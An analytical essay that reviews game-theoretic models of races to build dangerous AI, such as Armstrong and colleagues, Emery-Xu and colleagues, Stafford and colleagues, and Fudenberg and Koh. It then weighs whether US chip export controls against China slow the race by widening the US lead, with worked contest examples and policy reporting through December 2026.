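In a race to build a dangerous technology, contestants choose both how much effort to make and how to divide their resources between speed and safety. The shared risk depends on who finishes first and how careful that contestant was, so total effort predicts that risk poorly.

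Suppose two equal developers would each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if they finished first. A government then holds one of them back. The leader relaxes and cuts its risk to 5%. The laggard does less research but also skips most of its tests, so it would have a 60% chance of causing a disaster if it finished first. If the laggard still wins 15% of the time, the overall chance of disaster is 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 13%, which is higher than the original 10% even though total effort has fallen.

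Contestants may not take care even if a disaster would hurt them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). It argues that the risk of disaster doesn't affect a developer's decision if the developer expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system as soon as it holds back. The chance of disaster is then the same either way, so only the prize matters. The argument is weaker if a developer can lower the risk by going slowly or by winning with a safer design, and most of the other models allow one or the other.

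### A race that the leader cannot lose

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). Each team in their model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between 0 and 1.

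In contest terms, a team's capability is its head start, and the safety it gives up is its effort. But the race differs from an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, because a losing team never switches on its AI and so suffers nothing from its own carelessness.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the gap between them is Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition:

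leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, but it expects a payoff of 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5) from letting the leader win. A gap of 0.8 makes the race completely safe. With no gap, both teams abandon safety and disaster is certain.

The leader can use its lead this way only if it knows how large the lead is. When two teams know only their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, where e is the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. It would raise that level to 0.8 if it learned that its rival's capability was 0.2, but cut it to 0.1 if it learned that the rival's was 0.9.

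Knowing the other team's capability can raise or lower the average chance of disaster, depending on enmity and how much capabilities vary. If enmity is 1 and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 42% when both capabilities are known and 33% when each team knows only its own. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance is 67% when both are known and 78% when each team knows only its own. The race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities either.

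Adding teams makes a race with known capabilities more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

This model gives the clearest support for widening a lead. But it assumes that the highest-scoring team always wins and that a losing team can't cause a disaster.

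### When a reckless laggard can win

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same scores but adds luck. The leader's odds of winning are exp(m × d), where d is the difference in scores and m measures decisiveness. As m grows, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

With an enmity of 1 and known capabilities, the equilibrium has a simple form. Unless this would take it above 1, each state's safety is:

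safety = 1/(m × rival's chance of winning)

A state that is likely to win takes more care, because it has more to lose from a disaster. The table compares a race with m = 10 to one in which the highest score always wins:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety (m = 10) | Laggard's safety (m = 10) | Leader's chance of winning (m = 10) | Chance of disaster (m = 10) | Chance of disaster if the highest score always wins |
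|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 69% | 74% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 80% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 89% | 18% | 0% |

A larger lead is still safer because the laggard wins less often, even though it becomes more reckless. But with luck involved, a lead of 1 no longer removes the danger. In the row for that lead, the laggard wins only 11% of the time but accounts for just over half of the remaining risk.

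The benefit of a lead shrinks further if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example in its own tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. If the two count equally, the chance of disaster in the example stays at 90% from a tie up to a gap of 0.2, and is still 60% at a gap of 1. The leader's extra care also benefits the laggard, so the laggard has less reason to be careful.

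Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety if they are close. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In their main example, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when the decisiveness parameter m is above about 6.

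They illustrate these effects with historical races. The space race was close and public, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. Most countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not try to compete.

The missile race of the 1950s fits less easily. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production in 1957, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by the secrecy of the Soviet programme, since a state that suspects its own capability is low takes more risks when it can't see its rival's. A simpler explanation is that the United States tried harder because it thought it was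 far behind. There is only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Laggards with something to gamble on

The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), is that a lead can be more dangerous than a tie if the laggard is hostile and has a real chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time and choose in each period whether to deploy it. A state takes a larger risk if it deploys the most powerful version it can build than if it deploys a version it understands better. A state at the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without risk.

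The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. To see when a laggard gambles, suppose it will certainly lose unless it deploys now, and deploying has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it deploys and neither wins nor causes a disaster, it loses, as it would have without deploying.

| Enmity | Chance of winning by deploying now | Payoff from deploying | Payoff from waiting | Laggard's choice |
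|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | −0.641 | −0.9 | Deploy |
| 0.9 | 1% | −0.902 | −0.9 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 30% | −0.228 | −0.2 | Wait |

The laggard risks deploying while behind only when it badly wants to avoid losing and still has a reasonable chance of winning. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard can then deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, perhaps with a 1% chance of disaster instead of 11%. In the other two rows, the laggard would not deploy while behind but might after catching up, so a lead is safer than a tie.

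In the full model, the leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk itself, since winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues conclude that outside powers could sometimes make a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Helping the leader only a little could make a capable laggard desperate while leaving it dangerous.

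They think it may be better to reduce enmity, which never increases risk in their model. Making the technology safer can increase risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back if the chance of its most powerful version causing a disaster is slightly above 17%. If safety research brings that chance just below 17%, the laggard starts deploying and the overall risk rises.

The model leaves out the discouragement effect, because knowledge grows at the same rate however hard the states try. Stafford and colleagues look at the safest equilibrium when several exist, so real rivals could end up in a less safe one.

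Models of military research differ on whether a laggard spends less as the gap widens. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, found that the leader outspends the laggard and that both spend more when the laggard catches up, much as in Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. But in Koubi's (1999) *Military Technology Races*, the laggard spends more as it falls further behind. If the 1999 model fits, a policy that widens a lead to discourage a rival state could make the rival spend more.

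### Leaders that don't want to lose their lead

A leader can also create the danger if it would rather keep its lead than slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

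The firms' behaviour follows two main patterns. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a leader close enough to the limit of what is safe slows down while the laggard catches up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety research allows. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen.

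In one intermediate example, the leader has a lead of 0.1 and has just reached the limit of what is safe. Racing on is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the laggard will also slow down after catching up, but 0.340 if the laggard will keep racing. The leader's choice therefore depends on whether it expects the laggard to slow down too.

A larger lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the gap takes longer to close and the leader would have to give up more profit before the two firms could start pacing together. Suppose in this example that the chance of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that the leader slows down if its lead is below about 0.29 and races on indefinitely if it is above that. For the leader to slow down however large its lead is, the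 risk would have to be about a ninth higher.

Secrecy makes this worse. If rivals see a new system only when a firm deploys it, the firm can abandon the safe pace and build a lead before they can respond. In the intermediate case, if the maximum risk is low enough, a long enough delay makes the safe pace impossible to sustain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that choose between racing to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every economically important area) and pausing to maximise safety. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning, but not to zero, so it works more like a slowdown.

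When the states are nearly equal, both race unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough to outweigh the fear of losing. A wider gap makes it easier for the leader to pause, since it will probably still win. But in some cases a lead makes only the leader safer. The leader pauses, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

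The follower can account for most of the danger even if it never takes the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leading country that slows its AI research as much as it can without losing its lead, while the follower continues at full speed. The leader cuts capability research to 0.85% of its computing power, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 72%, and the follower alone has a 64% chance of causing one.

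### Fewer rivals, or no lead at all

The number of rivals can matter as well as the distance between them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that cutoff. The model supports consolidation because it leaves fewer competitors, but it doesn't show that a larger gap between two of them would help.

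*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) goes further and describes a race that becomes safe because nobody can take the lead. The model covers a takeoff period, in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value.

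In the model, when three labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results illustrate the labs' incentives rather than estimate the real risk.

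Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule because no lab can gain a lead by working faster. Each lab's research also now makes every lab's AI more dangerous, including its own, so it takes all of that added risk into account. Real open-source releases fall short of this because they come late and leave some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that a pact between states to share knowledge can prevent a race only when the gap between them is of certain sizes.

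The race is safest in Armstrong and colleagues' model when nobody can catch the leader, and in Gan's model when there is no leader. In both cases, going faster or cutting corners does little to change who wins. The danger is greatest between these extremes, where a contestant can still gain or lose the lead by taking more risk.

### What players do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants raced in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being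 the last.

The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. In their preregistered analyses, unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% versions. Players' general willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most reliable one was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also made more unsafe choices than players who were ahead.

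The evidence about the lead itself is fragile. In an analysis that adjusted for a player's first-round choice, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% if both players had just made a safe move (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the reduction was about 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

The effect also reversed after a player's own unsafe move. If the opponent's last move was safe, each extra step of lead then raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice by about 19%. The difference between the lead's effect after a safe move and after an unsafe one was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the 19% increase was real. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so a player's position partly reflects how willing they already were to take risks. An experiment that assigned leads at random would separate the effect of a lead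 from that willingness.

We could learn little about shared risk even from a clear result, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In an AI race, a laggard's accident could also harm the leader, so the leader might rush to finish first.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

| Assumption | Effect of a larger lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score always wins, both sides know the gap, and only the winner can cause a disaster | Safer, because the leader can take more care and still win | Armstrong and colleagues |
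| Neither side knows the other's capability | The leader can't adjust its safety to the size of its lead | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Luck can let the laggard win | Safer, but some danger remains because the laggard takes less care | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| The loser can also cause a disaster | Much less benefit, and none from a small lead in the example | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
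| The laggard is hostile and has a real chance of winning by cutting corners | More dangerous than a tie | Stafford and colleagues |
| The laggard is less hostile or has almost no chance of winning | Safer than a tie, if there is any risk at all | Stafford and colleagues |
| The leader profits from its lead and the risk is intermediate | More dangerous if the lead is too valuable to give up | Fudenberg and Koh |
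| The leader fears a catastrophe enough to pause, but the laggard does not | The leader is safer, but the laggard races | Roussel and colleagues |
| All labs share their findings immediately | No lab can gain a lead, and all of them slow down | Gan |

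## Would export controls slow the race by widening the lead?

Export controls on AI chips would slow the race if they raised the laggard's costs by more than they raised its desire to win. The slowdown would be small if the leader also had close rivals at home, as the leading US developers do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI developer Anthropic, has made the best-known argument that these restrictions could make AI safer.

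In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Amodei said that two evenly matched countries would both have good reason to keep pushing ahead, and that the United States would lose if it slowed itself down. He wanted to hold China back instead, using export controls to "widen the gap and give us a larger buffer". With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be first. He called this a guess that "may be futile".

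People who hope that controls will make the race safer could mean any of these claims:

- Controls discourage the laggard, so it tries less hard.
- Controls let the leader relax, because nobody is close behind.
- Controls buy time, which the leader then spends on safety.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei expected both countries to "race to build it as fast as they can". He doesn't claim that controls discourage China. Controls would work by limiting what China can build, however hard it tries.

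Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, claims that the leader could relax. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. At the time, estimates put US models at least several months ahead. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 to give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules.

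Amodei is most explicit about buying time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies slow down together, and estimates that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) urges the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

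Advocates also want the lead for its own sake. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that using AI to build better AI might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". This is hard to reconcile with the plan to use part of the lead for safety. If a lead grows by itself, each month the leader gives up now shrinks its later lead by more than a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader keeps racing when its lead is too valuable to give up.

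### Higher costs and higher stakes

Developers need chips to train models and run experiments. A Chinese lab that cannot buy the best chips has to use worse ones, pay smugglers or rent computing power abroad, so each unit of progress costs it more. Raising the laggard's cost lowers total effort in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, whereas subsidising the leader can raise total effort. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival, but that speeding up leaves less time to be careful.

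Controls may also change how much the laggard wants to win. Since only the ratio of cost to value affects effort, the earlier formula for the lottery contest becomes:

total effort = 1/(c₁/v₁ + c₂/v₂)

If all four numbers are 1, total effort is 0.5. Doubling the laggard's cost, c₂, lowers it to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.333. If the laggard's value, v₂, doubles as well, c₂/v₂ returns to 1 and total effort to 0.5.

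| Laggard's cost and value | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Laggard's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no controls) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 0.245 | 0.184 | 0.429 | 0.367 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

Export controls therefore reduce total effort only if they raise the laggard's cost of effort by a larger proportion than they raise the value it places on winning. The same is true in the all-pay auction, where effort also depends only on each side's ratio of value to cost.

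There are reasons to think that controls raise the value China places on catching up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that sees its AI companies this way will pay more to keep them in the race than their profits would justify. Talk of a durable US advantage also gives China reason to think it may not get a second chance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming US lead, and complains that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous but does less to demonstrate it.

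But Anthropic points out that China launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. Beijing already wanted to catch up, so the controls may have added little to that desire. Nobody has measured the change in v₂. The remarks Stan reports come from officials and state media, who have an interest in making controls look provocative.

Costs and values also change for reasons unrelated to controls. In an essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a doubling of the laggard's cost in six months. If both contestants' costs fell fourfold, total effort with the controls would be 1.33, a third less than the 2 they would produce without controls but well above the original 0.5. Amodei also observed that companies respond to cheaper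 training by spending more, because better models are worth so much. The race could therefore speed up even if controls make it slower than it would otherwise have been.

### Other ways for a laggard to compete

In these models, a laggard can respond only by changing its effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that a state that is falling behind could also steal the leader's AI models, sabotage its data centres or even attack them. They think these incentives would be very strong if the state expected the winner to dominate everyone else. They also doubt that AI companies will soon be secure enough to prevent theft by a well-resourced state. Without that security, a large lead would be hard to keep.

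Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that a state should prioritise slowing its rivals' AI development and not slowing its own. They count Amodei among the view's supporters, but his 2026 essays fit only half of it, since they favour slowing down at home as well as slowing rivals.

The disagreement is partly about whether a state can influence its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If each state chooses only once, racing is better for it whatever its rival does. Their case against racing assumes that a state's own behaviour affects whether its rival races, so that restraint or cooperation can move both sides from 1 to 3. If so, export controls could do harm by convincing China that the United States is racing. If China will race anyway, as Amodei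 expects, that harm is small.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in a single round the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry even less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that threaten both countries.

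### Leaders with rivals at home

A country can have several contestants in the race. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five US companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. Suppose four US companies and one Chinese company compete in a lottery contest, each with a unit cost of 1 and a prize value of 1. Each makes an effort of 0.16, for a total of 0.8.

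If controls raise the Chinese company's cost by a third or more, it drops out. Total effort falls only to 0.75, because each US company now has a better chance of winning and raises its effort by 17%, to 0.1875. The leaders therefore speed up when there are several US companies, whereas a single US company facing a single Chinese company eased off when its rival's cost doubled. In an all-pay auction, total effort would not fall.

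Chinese companies have stayed in the race despite the controls, so the example is too simple. They may value winning more than the example assumes, or there may be prizes for coming second. But it shows why holding back a foreign rival might not lead anyone to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes US AI companies as in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", and export controls don't change that.

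Recent experience fits this account. The United States has had export controls and a large advantage in chips, yet Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei also blamed commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom. In the November essay, Amodei conceded that a leading company "also accelerates the field", even if it leads to set an example on safety.

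Amodei's solution is to regulate US companies together. They "can all be brought under the same law", he told ChinaTalk, so each would know that the others were taking the same precautions. Export controls would help by weakening the objection that any such law would hand the race to China. On this view, controls would slow the leader only indirectly, by making the law politically easier to pass. In November 2026, Amodei was still only outlining what the law might contain, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Without such a law, the argument that controls would slow the race is missing the step in which the leader slows down.

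### The controls in December 2026

The US restrictions cover advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The first version, in 2022, restricted chips based on a combination of computing power and communication speed with other chips. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, responded with the H800, a chip with slower links that it could still sell to China. As Amodei told ChinaTalk, developers found ways to train models despite the slower links, and the US government closed the loophole in 2023.

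In January 2026, according to Analytics India Magazine, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, loosened its licensing rules, making it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) reports that the US government was to take 25% of the H200 revenue. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

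The change replaces a ban on these chips with something closer to a tax. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep the same revenue per chip, a Chinese buyer would pay a third more. Even if chips were a lab's only cost, this increase would lower total effort in the two-contestant example only from 0.5 to 0.43, whereas doubling the laggard's cost lowers it to 0.333.

By December, Congress was considering further controls (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The senators' stated aim was to preserve the US lead. The hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), and the committee's chairman opened by talking about national security. A government with this aim may go beyond controls and subsidise its own companies.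 Anthropic wants the United States to adopt AI faster and promote exports, which would raise the prize for US developers.

### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is the most direct way around export controls. At the hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation, had smuggled chips. Senators pressed him on how many chips had reached China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses the questions the hearing left unanswered.

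The quantity of smuggled chips matters because Amodei never expected controls to stop all smuggling. In his January 2025 essay, he argued that traders could hide $1 billion of chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that China would need millions of chips to match the United States. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If the charges are right, that one scheme diverted servers worth a quarter of the amount Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

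Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In early 2025, Amodei was less worried about this than about smuggling, because a supplier can cut off remote access at once. By September 2026, he was asking the US government to crack down on it.

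Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a lab make progress with less research and fewer chips. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling American models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that lets labs avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Anthropic also says a lab needs a minimum amount of computing power to distil a model effectively, so tighter chip controls could limit distillation too.

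Distillation also makes the contest more "empowering", in Sorokin and Matros's sense, because each advance by the leader gives the laggard more to learn from. In their empowering example, raising the laggard's cost still lowered total effort, but it made the leader work slightly harder.

Domestic chips offer Chinese labs the least help for now. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for the controls, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution. Nvidia argues that the controls help Huawei by sending it customers who would otherwise buy American chips. When ChinaTalk put this to Amodei in 2025, he agreed that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years but expected the critical period to end by 2030. The controls might therefore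 raise the laggard's costs in the years Amodei considers critical and lower them afterward. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive than he expects, the controls could make the race closer in its later stages.

### If both sides use controls

China could also restrict exports to the United States. If each side's controls doubled the other's costs, total effort in the lottery contest would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and neither side would gain a lead. Doubling only the laggard's cost would reduce total effort less, to 0.333. A designer who wanted only to reduce effort would therefore prefer controls that hurt both sides equally.

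### Has investment fallen?

Investment does not appear to have fallen on either side since the controls began. Amodei described US companies as spending more and more on training, and Anthropic says that Beijing has put enormous resources into chips while the controls were in force. The controls may still have discouraged some investment. Nobody can observe how much China would have invested without them, and the first controls came in October 2022, only weeks before the release of ChatGPT led investors everywhere to expect more from AI. Spending is also a poor measure of effort when costs change. In the lottery example, if the laggard's cost doubles and its value rises by 10%, it spends slightly more than before but makes only half as much progress.

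### How much of a lead can the leader spend?

Even if controls widen the lead, the leader has to be confident of how large the lead is before slowing down. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that R1, a model DeepSeek released that January, had temporarily cut the US lead from 18 months to 6. Amodei had judged that V3, the model DeepSeek used as the base for R1, came close to US models 7 to 10 months older. If the United States had spent six months of an 18-month lead on safety just before R1 appeared, losing another 12 months would have left it with no lead.

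A leader may not need a wider lead to take ordinary precautions. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold US advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that is right, the United States could adopt them with the lead it already has. The six-month delay that Amodei described is a much larger commitment, because it would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, or all of the lead that remained after R1.

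## Can anyone act as contest designer among rival states?

Nobody can set the rules for the United States and China the way a league sets them for its clubs. A national government comes closest to that role, but only over the companies in its own country. Between states, the nearest substitute for a designer is an agreement that each side has its own reasons to keep.

The theory asks four things of a designer:

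- It stands outside the contest and doesn't compete for the prize.
- It sets the rules before anyone makes an effort and can commit to them.
- It knows roughly how strong the contestants are.
- It has the power to enforce the rules.

Some contests have nobody who fits the role of designer, and Chowdhury and colleagues give war as an example. A designer meant to slow a dangerous race also has to want the competitors to put in less effort, and few governments want that from their own side.

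| Candidate | Outside the contest? | Able to commit? | Knows the contestants' strengths? | Able to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, over China | No | Weakly | Roughly | Only over what China buys from abroad |
| Countries that control chipmaking equipment | No, since the United States is one of them | Only while they agree | Roughly | Yes, for equipment |
| United Nations | Yes, but the rivals are members | Only if the rivals consent | Only what states disclose | No |
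| A government, over its own companies | At home, but not abroad | Yes, by passing a law | Yes, if it requires disclosure | Yes |

The United States can handicap China through export controls, but it is also trying to win the race. Its commitment to those controls is also weak, since it loosened its chip rules in January 2026.

The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the essential chipmaking machines, are closer to being outsiders. They could in principle slow both sides by restricting sales. But both are US allies, and so far they have followed the US in using export controls to hold back China.

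The United Nations doesn't compete for the prize. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN could not impose such a framework on the two leading states, because each has a veto in the Security Council. It could more plausibly supply inspectors for rules the rivals had already accepted.

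### When a contestant sets the handicap

A state that sets the rules for its own contest will choose the ones that help it win, although other rules would slow the race more. Suppose two equal states compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, each with a unit cost of 1, and one of them can change the costs. That state's expected payoff is the square of its chance of winning, whatever the costs are.

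| Change in costs | Total effort | Rule-setter's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both costs double | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rival's cost doubles | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Rule-setter's cost halves | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Rival's cost doubles and rule-setter's halves | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Doubling both costs slows the race most but doesn't benefit the rule-setter. The rule-setter benefits equally from doubling its rival's cost or halving its own, although only the first slows the race. It benefits most from doing both, as a government does when it combines export controls with subsidies. Total effort then falls to 0.4, but the rule-setter's own effort rises from 0.25 to 0.32.

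The rival can retaliate. Suppose each state can impose controls that double the other's cost, but loses 0.1 in sales by doing so. Each does better by imposing controls whatever the other does, so both impose them, and each ends up with a payoff of 0.15 instead of 0.25. Both are worse off, as in Root's model of mutual sabotage, although total effort halves. If the rival instead subsidises its own developers until its cost is back to 1, total effort returns to 0.5.

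The rival can also invest in escaping the rule, for example by building its own chip industry. Getting back to equality is worth 0.139 to it (0.25 − 0.111) if its cost has doubled, and 0.21 if its cost has quadrupled, so a harsher handicap is harder to keep in place. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, two equal rivals compete away the whole prize, so drawing level would gain the handicapped state nothing. It would invest in escaping only if it hoped to overtake.

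### A government and its own companies

A government can slow its own companies without favouring any of them. Suppose four equal companies compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, and a safety law raises their unit cost from 1 to 1.5. Total effort falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Each company still wins a quarter of the time and expects a payoff of 0.0625, because its rivals have slowed down too. The companies should not object to such a law as long as it covers everyone.

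A foreign company outside the law changes this. Add a Chinese company with a unit cost of 1:

| | No law | Law raises US companies' costs by half |
|---|---|---|
| Each US company's effort | 0.16 | 0.082 |
| Chinese company's effort | 0.16 | 0.245 |
| Total effort | 0.8 | 0.571 |
| Chinese company's chance of winning | 20% | 43% |

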